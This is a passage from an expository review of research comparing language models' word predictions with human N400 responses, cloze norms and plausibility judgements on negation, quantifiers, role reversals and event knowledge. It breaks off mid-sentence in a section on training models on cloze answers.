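Shivagunde and colleagues infer from the higher sensitivity of BERT and ALBERT that small test sets may have skewed earlier findings. Their numbers do not support this, because they measure something different from Ettinger's. The accuracy scores come from sentences without "not", so they reflect how well a model knows categories. The sensitivity scores count any change of top guess as a response to negation, including BERT-large's change from "bird" to "robin", which turns a false statement into an absurd one. Neither score shows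 whether the true ending became more probable than the false one.

The small size of Ettinger's set does not explain BERT's 0% on simple negative sentences. A model that got one in five of them right would score zero out of 18 less than 2% of the time. Shivagunde and colleagues calculate that the original set has a statistical power of 0.01, meaning almost no chance of detecting a difference between the two best models, but those models had tied at 100% on the affirmative sentences, so there was no difference to detect.

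The larger sets also show that a category question only loosely determines its answer. Two people completed 100 sentences from each set with one word, and their answers matched the target 58.5% of the time on the template set and 45.5% on the GPT-3-written one. The best model's top guess matched in about 40% of cases on both. People matched the target only 10% of the time on the role-reversal set, which has 1,500 sentences in which GPT-3 had to supply a verb for who did what to whom. GPT-3's top five guesses included the target verb for only 24.6% of these sentences, though it had written them itself. This is less striking than Shivagunde and colleagues find it, because people also rarely guessed which of many suitable verbs was the target.

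### "Few" and "rarely"

Quantifiers test the same ability with words that weaken a claim without denying it. Urbach and Kutas (2010) recorded the N400 to the last noun in sentences like "Most farmers grow crops" and "Most farmers grow worms", and in the same sentences with "few" instead of "most". "Few" shrank the difference between the two nouns, but "crops" still evoked a smaller N400 than "worms", although people who judged the finished sentences found "Few farmers grow crops" less plausible than "Few farmers grow worms".

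Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Rarely a problem?*, ran all 960 sentences from these experiments through 22 autoregressive models, from GPT-2 with 117 million parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. They had already used such sentences to model the N400 with recurrent networks, but had not scored the networks' predictions. They counted a model as correct if it gave the typical word ("crops") a higher probability than the atypical one ("worms") after "most" or "often", and the reverse after "few" or "rarely". The sentences form 240 pairs for each type of quantifier.

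Accuracy after "most" rose with size and accuracy after "few" fell. The smallest GPT-2 was right in 14.2% of the "few" pairs and the largest in 8.8%, while GPT-3 fell from 9.2% at 2.7 billion parameters to 3.8% at 175 billion. Michaelov and Bergen describe this as inverse scaling, a term for tasks on which models get worse as they grow. The table shows the same scores as the share of pairs in which the typical word was the more probable one:

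| Model | Typical word favoured after "most" | Typical word favoured after "few" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest | 85.0% | 85.8% |
| GPT-2, largest | 94.2% | 91.2% |
| GPT-3, 2.7 billion | 91.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 97.5% | 96.2% |
| OPT, 125 million | 86.7% | 87.1% |
| OPT, 13 billion | 96.7% | 96.7% |

Both columns rise together, so the quantifier has almost no effect on which word a model favours. In 240 pairs, the largest GPT-3 switched from the typical word after "most" to the atypical one after "few" six times, and made the reverse switch three times. Larger models are better at predicting typical words, such as "crops" for what farmers grow, and the scoring counts these as errors after "few". Michaelov and Bergen also attribute the pattern to growing sensitivity to typicality and low sensitivity to quantifiers. They argue that larger models' predictions increasingly resemble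 people's immediate responses, including where these conflict with considered judgement.

Michaelov and Bergen considered the objection that "Few farmers grow crops" may be the start of a longer, sensible sentence, such as "Few farmers grow crops in the winter". In a second experiment they added a full stop and included its surprisal in the total. The general trend remained, but the largest models recovered a little. The score of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained further on human-written and highly rated answers, rose from 4.2% to 11.2% on "few". Michaelov and Bergen leave open whether this was the start of a recovery at larger scales, as other researchers have seen on some inverse-scaling tasks.

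Gupta (2023), in *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models*, disputes the inverse scaling, using the word probabilities that Michaelov and Bergen had released. When Gupta removed the quantifier from the sentences and repeated the comparison, the curves looked almost identical, so the original measure reflects typicality and hardly reflects the quantifier. Gupta also argues that "oil" is only one of many atypical things that postmen might carry, so a model could understand "few" and still not favour that word. The argument resembles Nieuwland and Kuperberg's about robins and trees. "Few postmen carry oil" is true but a strange thing to say, so a good predictor of text need not rank "oil" above "mail".

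One of Gupta's results is hard to accept. He reports that for GPT-2 large, the typical word was not among the 100 most probable words in any of the sentences, though "nuts" should be among them after "squirrels gather". Looking up the wrong tokens could produce this result. The comparison without quantifiers does not depend on it.

Gupta's alternative keeps the word the same and changes the quantifier. "Mail" should have a higher surprisal after "Few postmen carry" than after "Most postmen carry", and "oil" should have a lower one. Gupta divides each word's surprisal by its number of tokens, which departs from the usual definition but makes no difference when the compared words are the same. By this measure, models improved with size, reaching about 61% for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, where chance is 50%. On another of his measures, which tests each quantifier separately, models handled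 "few" better than "most", and larger models were worse at "most". Whether models appear to get better or worse at quantifiers as they grow therefore depends on how the same probabilities are compared.

Gupta's same-word comparison and Michaelov and Bergen's two-word comparison measure different parts of the human result. In people, "few" shifts the N400 in the expected direction, but the typical word still produces a smaller N400 than the atypical one. The largest GPT-3 also gave the typical word the higher probability, and its probabilities moved in the expected direction somewhat more often than not. The models differ from the N400 more in how consistently the quantifier affects them than in the direction of the effect. The newest models in any of these tests date from 2022, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

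### Reading a probability or asking a question

All these scores come from the probability of a word in a sentence. A chatbot user would instead ask whether few farmers grow crops, or whether a robin is a bird. The model then assigns probabilities to words such as "yes" and "no" after the question, and training does not force these to agree with the probability of "crops" after "Few farmers grow". A model might favour "yes" after most questions, for example, or answer correctly because its training text contains many similar questions with correct answers.

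Lialin and colleagues compared the two approaches on another negation task, in which the model must choose "not" over "really" in "It was ___ sane, it was really insane". First they calculated the probability of the whole sentence with each word and took the more probable version as GPT-2's answer. Then they asked the same thing as a yes/no question, worded several ways, where guessing would again give about 50% accuracy.

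| GPT-2 size | Whole-sentence probability | "It was really insane. Was it sane?" | "Is Sentence 1 synonym of Sentence 2?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 53.3% | 51.6% | 59.6% |
| Medium | 52.8% | 58.2% | 50.2% |
| Large | 59.0% | 55.6% | 46.8% |
| XL | 60.6% | 61.4% | 48.4% |

No wording was best for every model. The question about synonyms helped the smallest model and brought the two largest below chance. GPT-2 scores close to chance in most cells, so the table is better evidence that the method affects the score than that either method measures what the model knows. With GPT-3, Shivagunde and colleagues found that adding an instruction before the sentence lowered accuracy on the affirmative category sentences from 65.9% to 55.9% on the template set, and from 63.3% to 55.2% on the set written by GPT-3. Sensitivity stayed at 100%.

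A model may therefore answer a question poorly because of its wording, and a good answer does not guarantee that the model's word probabilities take account of "not". Similarly, in one experiment, readers judged "Few farmers grow crops" implausible, but "crops" still evoked a smaller N400 than "worms". A model's answers are best compared with plausibility judgements, and its word probabilities with the N400. A model that called the sentence implausible but still gave "crops" a higher probability than "worms" would resemble people on both measures.

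## Role reversals and unlikely events

Changing the order of a sentence's words can alter its meaning as much as adding "not" does, and it also leaves the words as closely related as before. "The restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had served" describes an ordinary event. Swapping "customer" and "waitress" gives a sentence in which the customer served the waitress, which rarely happens. Psycholinguists call this a role reversal, because the two nouns swap the roles of agent (whoever acts) and patient (whoever the action affects).

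Wing-Yee Chow and colleagues recorded the N400 to the verb in pairs of sentences in which two nouns swapped roles, in a study published online in 2015 and in print in 2016. Volunteers who completed the sentences took the roles into account. Ettinger reports that a verb's cloze probability was on average .233 higher in the context it suited than in the reversed one. The N400, however, was about the same size in both. It did grow when Chow and colleagues replaced one noun with another that made the verb less likely. For example, "evicted" evoked a larger N400 after "which realtor the landlord had" than after "which tenant the landlord had".

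### Two explanations

Chow and colleagues suggest that a reader's first guess at the verb comes from the nouns in its clause, whatever their roles. "Customer" and "waitress" lead the reader to expect "served" in either order. In a commentary on the study, Kim, Oines and Sikos (2015) describe the proposal as two steps, in which the reader picks out the verb's arguments (the nouns that take part in the event) and then activates verbs associated with them. In a second experiment, the noun that Chow and colleagues had replaced appeared elsewhere in the sentence. The replacement still enlarged the N400, which showed that a noun's presence somewhere in the sentence is not enough.

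*Prediction as memory retrieval* (Chow, Momma and colleagues, 2016), a reply to commentaries, restates the claim that initial predictions depend on what the arguments mean and not on their roles, which come into play later. A Mandarin experiment supports this, using sentences in which both nouns come before the verb. When the thief was arresting the cop, the N400 to "arrest" stayed small, but it grew when "that evening" stood between the nouns and the verb. Time cannot be the whole explanation, though, because people who have to complete role-reversed sentences quickly still favour the verb that suits the roles, even when researchers carefully match the timing and sentences to those of an N400 experiment.

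Kim and Osterhout (2005), in *The independence of combinatory semantic processing*, had explained a similar finding differently. They gave 24 students sentences like "The hearty meal was devouring the kids", in which the grammar makes the meal the eater. If readers follow the grammar first, they should find this senseless, and "devouring" should evoke an N400. The students accepted only 2% of these sentences as normal English, but "devouring" evoked no reliably larger N400 than "devoured" did in "The hearty meal was devoured by the kids". Instead, it evoked a P600 that began about 550 milliseconds after the word.

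Kim and Osterhout attribute this to semantic attraction. "Meal" fits so well as the thing devoured that readers interpret it that way despite the grammar, and "devouring" looks like a mistake for "devoured". In a second experiment, 29 other students read sentences like "The dusty tabletops were devouring", whose subjects make no sense as either eater or food. These verbs evoked a larger N400 and no P600. Tabletops are as inanimate as meals, so the P600 in the first experiment cannot have come simply from readers expecting a passive verb after an inanimate subject.

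Both accounts explain why "devouring" evoked a larger N400 after "tabletops" than after "meal", since only "meal" is associated with the verb. Semantic attraction also explains the P600, which the account based on a first guess from the nouns does not address. But semantic attraction fits the sentence about the waitress and the customer less well, because no other ending on "served" would make that sentence sensible, and it does not obviously explain why "that evening" brings the N400 effect back. Both accounts also depend on the absence of an N400 difference, which is hard to establish. "Devouring" evoked a slightly larger N400 than "devoured" in both of Kim and Osterhout's experiments, and the difference came close to statistical significance in one 50-millisecond window of the first experiment (p = .07).

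### BERT on the reversed sentences

Ettinger took 88 sentences from Chow's materials and had BERT predict the verb. BERT-large ranked the most common human answer first in 13.6% of them and in its top five in 37.5%. BERT-base scored 14.8% and 27.3%. These scores are far lower than on the commonsense set, but people also agree less on the verb in these sentences. Ettinger sorted the sentences into four groups by the share of people who gave the most common answer, and in three of the groups that share never exceeded a third. BERT-large's top-five score rose from 28.0% in the least predictable group to 52.9% in the most predictable. Low predictability is a worse problem in the larger role-reversal set that GPT-3 wrote.

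Ettinger's preference test compares the probability of one verb in the two orders. The verb was more probable in the right order in 86.4% of cases for BERT-large and 75.0% for BERT-base. Requiring a margin of .01 lowered the scores to 43.2% and 31.8%. Ettinger concludes that BERT is much less sensitive to roles than people, whose cloze probabilities differ by .233 on average between the two orders. A fixed margin is a strict criterion when many verbs are possible, as it was for the commonsense endings. Even so, BERT usually favored the right order, whereas N400 amplitude hardly differed between the two.

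A model could do fairly well here by using only one of the nouns, since waitresses serve people whatever the other noun is. To test this, Ettinger replaced the object with "one", the subject with "other", or both.

| Version of the sentence | BERT-base: human answer in top five | BERT-large: human answer in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Intact ("which customer the waitress had") | 27.3% | 37.5% |
| Generic object ("which one the waitress had") | 26.1% | 18.2% |
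| Generic subject ("which customer the other had") | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Both generic ("which one the other had") | 18.2% | 14.8% |

BERT-base lost little accuracy when Ettinger removed either noun alone, so it seems to have relied mostly on one or the other. BERT-large lost about half its correct answers in each case, which suggests that it used the two nouns together. Ettinger left the openings of the sentences in place, and an opening like "The restaurant owner forgot" already points to "served". This may be why neither model's accuracy fell to zero when both nouns were removed.

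The models' guesses differ in the same way. BERT-large proposed "attacked", "killed" and "eaten" when the bear was the agent and the girl the victim, but not when the roles were reversed. BERT-base proposed "killed" and "bitten" in both orders. For the waitress and the customer, both models ranked "served" first in either order, though BERT-large gave it a probability .6 higher when the waitress was the agent. Ettinger infers that BERT is sensitive to word order but weak on what the roles imply about events.

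### Swapped nouns, changed verbs and replaced nouns

*A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (Lee, Nair and Feldman, 2024) compares models with the N400 by looking for a pattern across three kinds of sentence from the two EEG studies.

| Condition | Pairs | Plausible | Implausible | N400 difference in people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap-arguments | 120 | "which customer the waitress served" | "which waitress the customer served" | Little or none |
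| Change-verb | 96 | "The hearty meal was devoured" | "The hearty meal was devouring" | Little or none |
| Replace-argument | 120 | "which illustrator the author had hired" | "which readers the author had hired" | Clear |

They tested three sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 774 million parameters, and two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa. For each pair they calculated a surprisal effect:

surprisal effect = surprisal of the verb in the implausible sentence − surprisal of the verb in the plausible sentence

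An effect of zero means that the model did not distinguish the two sentences.

Like people, the models showed a larger effect when a noun was replaced than when two were swapped, and in the smallest GPT-2 swapping had no effect. But the change-verb sentences produced by far the largest effect in all seven models, although they hardly affect the N400. Lee and colleagues conclude that people process both kinds of role change alike and that the models do not. They suggest that the models rely on cues from particular words, and that a model may treat "devoured" and "devouring" as separate vocabulary items instead of forms of one verb.

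The swap-arguments and replace-argument conditions change the context before the same verb, while the change-verb condition changes the verb after the same context. The effect in the change-verb condition therefore includes any general difference in how likely "devoured" and "devouring" are after "was". People's judgements and the P600 also show that they notice "The hearty meal was devouring" is wrong, so a high surprisal at "devouring" matches those two measures but not the N400.

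Another result in the paper is closer to the human data than this conclusion suggests. Lee and colleagues also compared "devouring" after "dusty tabletops" with the same verb after "hungry boys", and found a much larger surprisal effect than with "hearty meal". The N400 in people was also larger after "tabletops" than after "meal". An association between the subject and the verb seems to reduce the surprisal effect in models, as it does the N400, but not to eliminate it.

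Lee and colleagues also looked for plausibility information in the earlier layers of four models. At each layer they trained a simple classifier to tell from the verb's vector whether the verb suited its sentence. The classifiers were almost always right on the change-verb sentences, but the endings "-ed" and "-ing" were enough to identify the answer. With swapped or replaced nouns, accuracy stayed near chance for the smallest GPT-2 and reached about 70% for GPT-2 medium and BERT-large. It reached 80–90% for RoBERTa-large, then fell back to 70% in the last layers for swapped nouns. A model may therefore contain some information about roles that its word probabilities don't fully reflect. The result depends on the method, because Gaussian surprisal, which Li and colleagues measured layer by layer, did not detect role reversals.

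A model might also do badly because it confuses the agent with the patient. Lee and colleagues examined this through attention, the step in which a model updates one token's vector using the vectors of others. Each layer has several attention heads, which weight the other tokens differently. In the smallest GPT-2 and in RoBERTa-large, they chose the head that gave the most weight to the subject when processing the verb. With swapped nouns, GPT-2's head gave the subject an average weight of .53 and the object about .18, in both plausible and implausible sentences. RoBERTa's head gave about .69 and .06. Lee and colleagues infer that the models identify the subject but make poor use of this information in judging the verb. This evidence is weak because they chose the heads for their attention to the subject, which in these sentences is also the nearest noun before the verb. A head that attended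 to the nearest noun would produce the same figures.

Of the seven models, the smallest GPT-2 was the closest to the N400, and the larger ones were closer to people's considered interpretations. With "few" and "rarely", however, larger models' probabilities had moved away from people's considered judgements. Increasing a model's size therefore does not consistently bring it closer to either human measure.

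### Impossible and merely unlikely events

Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) asked whether language models are equally good at rejecting impossible and unlikely events in *Event knowledge in large language models*. Their main set has 128 pairs in which swapping the two nouns makes the event impossible ("The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher") and 129 in which it makes the event unlikely ("The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny"). Another 395 pairs change the object, as in "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". A model is right if it gives the plausible sentence the higher probability. Volunteers rated every sentence from 1 to 7 for plausibility or typicality, and the human score is the share of pairs in which the plausible sentence had the higher average rating.

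| | Impossible reversal | Unlikely reversal | Unlikely object |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 95% | 99% |
| MPT (30 billion parameters) | 97% | 84% | 93% |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 93% | 75% | 89% |
| GPT-2 XL | 95% | 74% | 88% |
| RoBERTa-large | 98% | 78% | 91% |
| BERT-large | 95% | 77% | 86% |

The models came close to people on impossible events but fell well short on unlikely ones. The human score is somewhat inflated because it pools about 23 ratings for each sentence in the main set, which smooths out individual mistakes. Kauf and colleagues also excluded volunteers whose ratings did not separate the impossible sentences from their plausible versions by at least one point, which partly explains the 100% human score.

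Some of the researchers' plausibility labels were also debatable. They labelled "The dentist assisted the orderly" implausible, but people rated it as more plausible than the reverse. Human ratings clearly favoured "The craftsman taught the trainee" over "The trainee taught the craftsman", yet only one of the five models preferred it. Kauf and colleagues also tested 38 pairs such as "The cop is arresting the criminal" and its reversal. People got all of these right and the models averaged 85%, so unclear sentences do not explain the whole gap between people and models.

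It is harder to rule out that the models were detecting animacy violations, in which a thing does what only a person or animal can do. A model could learn that laptops do not buy things without knowing much about buying. Kauf and colleagues argue against this explanation using the award and battle sentences, which also have a person acting on a thing, yet the models did worse on them than on the laptop sentences. But neither sentence in such a pair breaks an animacy rule, so models that were good at detecting violations and less good at anything else would produce the same result. Lee and colleagues raise the same doubt about the high scores.

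Results from much simpler programs support this reading. One of them, the Structured Distributional Model, uses statistics about which nouns appear with which verbs in which grammatical roles. It got 90% of the impossible pairs right but was at chance on the unlikely reversals. Telling possible from impossible events in this set therefore requires little more than knowing what sort of noun goes with a verb. The larger models' 74–84% on unlikely reversals is better evidence of event knowledge, because both sentences have the same words and either noun could fill either role. Among seven autoregressive models, accuracy on these reversals rose steadily with size, and even the smallest model did well on the impossible pairs.

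The probability of a sentence on its own is a much weaker guide to its plausibility. In people's ratings of the impossible pairs, the more plausible a sentence was, the less plausible its reversal tended to be (a correlation of −.29). The models' probabilities for a sentence and its reversal were positively correlated (.57 to .95), because both contain the same words and common words raise both probabilities. When Kauf and colleagues replaced the words with near-synonyms, as in "The instructor purchased the computer", human ratings hardly changed (a correlation of .90 with the originals), while the models' correlations were between .27 and .56.

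### When the impossible word is the related one

In tests like these, the possible sentence is usually also the typical one, so a model can succeed by favouring typical events. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) separated possibility from typicality with materials from an earlier study of human readers. One sentence begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" and has five possible endings. "Doctor" is typical, "patient" and "guest" are unlikely but possible, and "medication" and "stamp" are impossible. Of the last four, only "patient" and "medication" are related to the rest of the sentence. There were 154 comparisons in English for each pair of ending types.

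Michaelov and colleagues tested several dozen base models, which have had no further training as chatbots. They compared the probabilities of whole sentences with a full stop at the end, to discourage readings in which "medication" begins a longer phrase. The table gives the share of comparisons in which a model favoured the possible ending:

| Model | "Doctor" over "medication" | "Patient" over "medication" | "Guest" over "stamp" | "Guest" over "medication" |
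|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 560 million parameters | 89.0% | 78.1% | 84.5% | 41.3% |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 92.3% | 74.2% | 82.6% | 41.3% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 93.5% | 72.9% | 74.8% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 98.1% | 79.4% | 79.4% | 31.0% |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion | 96.1% | 76.8% | 80.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 97.4% | 79.4% | 77.4% | 38.7% |

Every model scored below chance (50%) when the possible ending was unrelated and the impossible one was related. The best score was 42.6%. Results were similar on a smaller Mandarin set of 57 comparisons, where one model scored exactly 50%.

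The models' predictions partly reflect who can discover things. They favoured "guest" over "stamp" about three-quarters of the time or more, although neither word is related to cures. When this sensitivity conflicts with relatedness, relatedness has the stronger effect. Michaelov and colleagues checked this with a regression on the English items that controlled for how typical and how common each word was. More common words were more likely to be favoured, but relatedness still had a strong effect of its own.

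An earlier comparison supports the same conclusion. In it, someone who has forgotten a pillow fills an old sweater with "leaves", which would work, or "water", which would not. The sentence writers had balanced how related the two words were to the context. Michaelov and colleagues report that GPT-3 on average gave "leaves" the higher probability, but BERT and RoBERTa did not consistently do so.

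The human volunteers rated the impossible endings as clearly less plausible than the possible ones, so the models diverge from people's considered judgement, but they may diverge less from people's first responses. Michaelov and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers learned that someone had visited an art museum and had waited "in a long". Both "painting" and "toothbrush" are nonsensical endings, but the readers' responses showed that they expected "painting" more.

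Training did not remove the bias. Michaelov and colleagues tested ten Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at 20 points during training. The models improved on the other comparisons, but none rose above chance at preferring a possible but unrelated ending to an impossible but related one, and the larger models, if anything, got worse. Michaelov and colleagues warn that more training data could aggravate the problem. Results from newer model families are mixed. Gemma 2 did much worse than the first Gemma, but the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 did about as well as the half-billion version, and the larger OLMo 2 did slightly better than the smaller.

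The percentages may not hold for the leading models of 2026, because all of the models tested date from 2024 or earlier and the largest is small by comparison. Michaelov and colleagues left out chat models because they wanted to study the knowledge that shapes a model's predictions, not its ability to answer questions.

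## Model predictions against large collections of human completions

The sentence sets about waitresses, robins and bulletproof vests are small, and their writers chose in advance which endings to compare. Cloze norms avoid both limits because researchers ask many people to finish thousands of sentences and keep every answer. They can then measure how much of a model's probability goes to the words people wrote.

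### The norms

Most of these comparisons use the English collection by Peelle, Miller and colleagues (2020), *Completion norms for 3085 English sentence contexts*. They aimed to write at least two predictable and two unpredictable sentences for each of 615 words, then deleted the last word of each sentence. Paid online participants typed "the first word that enters your mind", and at least 100 people completed each sentence. The researchers checked the 326,673 answers by hand and changed about 1%, mostly to correct spelling or merge variants. For example, they changed "deet" to "deer" in a sentence about a hunter and some antlers.

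People agree on how to complete some sentences far more than others. For "The baby's face puckered when she ate something", 94% wrote "sour". For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", 43% wrote "hive", 19% "swarm", 9% "bee", 8% "nest" and 6% "wasp". Peelle and colleagues measure the spread of answers by entropy, the average surprisal of the answers, which is zero when everyone writes the same word. The baby sentence has an entropy of 0.48 bits and the bee sentence 2.66.

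The answers include 13,438 different words, so the figure of about 52,000 completions must count a word once for each sentence it completes. That gives roughly 17 different answers per sentence.

### How closely the models agree with people

Buxó-Lugo and colleagues compared the norms with three models of similar size, GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and RoBERTa-base, using the logit lens to get word probabilities from every layer. In all three models, the correlation with cloze probability was highest at the last layer. Pythia had the highest rank correlation, .452. Agreement was weaker for less common answers.

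The models agreed with each other much better than with people. The Pearson correlation between the last-layer probabilities of GPT-2 and Pythia was .92, against .425 between Pythia and people. Sampling noise in the human completions exaggerates this contrast somewhat. If one person in 100 wrote a word, another 100 people might not produce it at all. This noise lowers any correlation with cloze, but it doesn't affect the correlation between two models' probabilities.

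RoBERTa matched people less well than the other two models. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues warn against concluding from this that people read by predicting the next word, since the models also differ in training data and design. The comparison may also have been unfair to RoBERTa, because the test sentences had no full stop after the blank, and leaving it out had lowered masked models' scores on the commonsense set.

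### Which answers the models underrate

Jacobs and McCarthy (2020), in *The human unlikeness of neural language models in next-word prediction*, had already reported that models give too little probability to the words people guess, especially to content words such as nouns and verbs. Jacobs is also an author of *surprisal is Not a Theory* and of two larger studies of the Peelle norms, so these findings come from overlapping groups and, for the most part, the same data. The first of the larger studies is by Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang (2024), *Large-scale cloze evaluation*. The second is by Jacobs and Grobol (2026), *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*. Between them they give these top guesses for the bee sentence:

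| Source | Five most likely endings, in order |
|---|---|
| People | hive, swarm, bee, nest, wasp |
| RoBERTa-base | swarm, bee, hive, sting, spider |
| GPT-2 | bee, swarm, hive, black, bad |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | lot, swarm, bee, new, threat |
| Pythia, 160 million | swarm, bee, new, pest, h |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | swarm, bee, h, was, colony |

Both studies scored only the first token of each human answer. "H" and "was" are probably the first tokens of "hive" and "wasp", and "New", "black" and "bad" look like the start of longer phrases. First-token scoring makes the models look better, because the probability of "was" includes every continuation that begins with that token.

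The models still fell well short of matching people's answers. In the 2024 study, Pythia-160M ranked people's most common answer first only 28% of the time. The study also compared human answers with the model's 40 likeliest guesses for each sentence, 123,400 guesses in all. Of these, 17,147 were also human answers, but 39,995 other human answers were missing from the model's lists. Many of the missing answers must be words that only one or two people wrote.

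Jacobs and colleagues also found that the model ranks people's common answers too low and their rare answers too high. Some of this is inevitable, because whenever two rankings agree imperfectly, the top items in one will on average rank lower in the other, and the bottom items will rank higher.

The shortfall in probability is more informative. In the 2026 study, answers that three-quarters of people gave had an average probability of about .25 in the best-fitting model, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia. The average was about right only for answers that nearly everyone or almost nobody gave. Jacobs and Grobol then rescaled the model's probabilities to sum to one over the words people had written for each sentence. After rescaling, the model gave slightly too much probability to near-unanimous answers and still too little to most others, so the probability it had given to words that nobody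 wrote explains only part of the mismatch.

Larger models fitted the norms better, though the rank correlation stayed below .5. In studies of reading times, smaller models usually fit better. Jacobs and Grobol relate the advantage of larger models on the norms to how much a model relies on short word sequences. They built a 5-gram model, which predicts a word from counts of sequences of up to five words, taken here from Wikipedia. Its scores had a rank correlation of .57 with those of the 70-million-parameter Pythia and .44 with those of the 2.8-billion-parameter one, but only .18 with human answers.

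People's cloze answers differ systematically from ordinary text. *Cloze but no cigar* (Smith and Levy, 2011) compared them with 5-gram probabilities from web text. According to Jacobs and colleagues, it found that people's answers were more concrete, more familiar, more varied and more closely related to the preceding words. A model that matched its training text perfectly would therefore still underestimate how often people give such answers.

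### Whether the answers mean similar things

A model could miss people's exact words and still offer good substitutes, such as "colony" for "hive". To test this, the 2024 study took vectors from a middle layer of Pythia-160M for each answer and fitted clusters to them. Clusters fitted to the model-only answers described the human-only answers much worse than clusters fitted to the human-only answers themselves. The study concludes that the model's guesses and people's answers differ in meaning as well as wording. However, it excluded the answers that people and the model shared, so it compared the groups most likely to differ.

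Jacobs and Grobol's later test found more agreement. They gave each word a vector averaged over all the sentences it completed, once for human answers and once for a model's guesses, and listed its 20 nearest neighbours in each set. They measured overlap as the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of different words in the two lists together. It averaged 48.7% for the 70-million-parameter Pythia and 49.8% for the 2.8-billion-parameter one, which means that about 13 of the 20 neighbours were the same. All the vectors came from the largest Pythia, which probably raised the overlap, since a word's vector depends partly on the word itself. Model size made very little difference to this measure of similarity in meaning, although it clearly improved the match in probabilities.

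### Similar fits, different computations

Buxó-Lugo and colleagues focused more on how the models arrive at their probabilities than on how well the models fit people. In GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the probability of people's answers changed sharply between the second-to-last layer and the last. In Pythia, it rose gradually from layer to layer.

They then ran the models on the Provo Corpus, a set of 55 short passages from news, popular science and fiction. For each of 2,398 passage beginnings, they took a model's ten most likely tokens at every layer and counted how many were real words, a measure they call lexicality. Pythia's early layers produced almost no real words. One beginning describes Easter Island's ecosystem as "suffering from the effects of", and Pythia's predictions at layer 2 were mostly strings of brackets. By about layer 10, most of its predictions were words. RoBERTa's lexicality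 started high, dropped in the middle layers and recovered. GPT-2's stayed fairly high, dipped just before the end and then rose sharply.

Some of this difference may come from the logit lens. GPT-2 and RoBERTa each use one table of numbers to turn input tokens into vectors and final vectors into token scores, whereas Pythia learns a separate table for each step. Applying Pythia's output table to an early layer may therefore produce brackets even if the layer contains useful information about words. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues also attribute Pythia's early results to the separate tables, but they treat this as one of the ways the models compute differently.

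They conclude that surprisal values from different models are not interchangeable tests of Surprisal Theory. They want researchers to say which features of a model they consider plausible as an account of human reading, instead of simply choosing the best-fitting model.

They also point to the Natural Stories Corpus, a widely used set of reading times. In 2025 its maintainers announced that the original release had misaligned the times with the words by one position. Surprisal had predicted the misaligned times well, which Buxó-Lugo and colleagues take as a sign that researchers had not understood what they were fitting. But a difficult word often slows reading of the next word too, which would explain some of that success.

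Levy's proof implies that surprisal does not depend on internal details, which surprisal theorists regard as a strength. Futrell, Gibson and Levy (2020), whom Buxó-Lugo and colleagues quote at length, argue that surprisal measures the work of updating beliefs about any hidden structure, whether a parse tree or a vector, because "the latent representation literally does not enter into the equation". Levy's version of the result assumes that each possible structure determines the words it contains, as Brothers and Kuperberg (2021) explain.

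The equation that the reply defends is about the reader's own probabilities, so a model's surprisal tests the theory only as far as the model's probabilities resemble the reader's. A correlation of about .45 with cloze leaves that resemblance in doubt. The differences between layers matter more for the separate question of how people arrive at their expectations, which a good fit at the last layer cannot answer.

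### What the cloze task distorts

The mismatch could arise even if the models were accurate, because cloze probability is an imperfect measure of what people expect. It treats each answer as a random draw from one set of expectations that everyone shares. Suppose instead that everyone gives "hive" a probability of .4 and "swarm" .3, but always writes the most likely word. The cloze probability would then be 1 for "hive" and 0 for "swarm". A model that gave them .4 and .3 would match people's expectations exactly but seem to underestimate "hive". Jacobs and Grobol also suggest that people may not choose words strictly in proportion to how active the words are in their minds.

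Scoring exact words also hides partial agreement. In the Provo Corpus, one passage begins "With schools still closed, cars still buried and streets still". Only 7% of people guessed the next word, "blocked", but 79% supplied a verb and 72% a word ending in "-ed". Completions also depend on whether people hear or read the sentence. In the *Munich Sentence (MuSe) Database*, a set of German norms, entropy was on average 0.31 bits higher for heard sentences than for read ones.

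Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, investigated why GPT-2's surprisal predicts reading times better than cloze does. It did so on all four of their eye-tracking measures, though not on two measures from readers who pressed a key to see each word. They then degraded GPT-2's probabilities in three ways:

- They drew only as many words from GPT-2 as there were human answers, and calculated probabilities from the counts.
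- They grouped similar tokens, so that "couch" and "sofa" could share one probability.
- They gave rare tokens almost no probability.

Each change weakened the fit to reading times. With the limited number of draws, GPT-2 no longer did better than cloze, so cloze may have been at a disadvantage mainly because it was based on only 40 to 90 answers per word. A larger sample would help, but Nair and Oh point out that people would still be producing words without time pressure, so they recommend timed versions of the task.

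Measuring predictability with a language model instead of cloze probability can change a theoretical conclusion. Brothers and Kuperberg had people read words such as "glasses" in contexts where about 91%, 20% or 1% of other people had predicted them. Reading time fell linearly as cloze probability rose, which suggests that predictable words speed up reading but very unlikely words do not slow it further. Surprisal Theory instead predicts that reading time keeps rising as words become less likely, even among very unlikely words. According to Nair and Oh, a later analysis of the same reading times with GPT-2's probabilities did not support a linear relationship.

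### Moving models towards human answers

Eisape, Zaslavsky and Levy (2020), in *Cloze Distillation*, tried training a model on cloze answers. They first compared five models with the Provo answers, about 40 for each of 2,689 passage beginnings, using Kullback–Leibler divergence. This measure is zero when the model's probabilities equal the cloze probabilities and grows as the model gives less probability to words people chose. GPT-2 came closest, at 2.30. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads one word at a time and keeps a summary of what it has read, scored 3.74.

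They then trained the LSTM further to reduce a mixture of two quantities:

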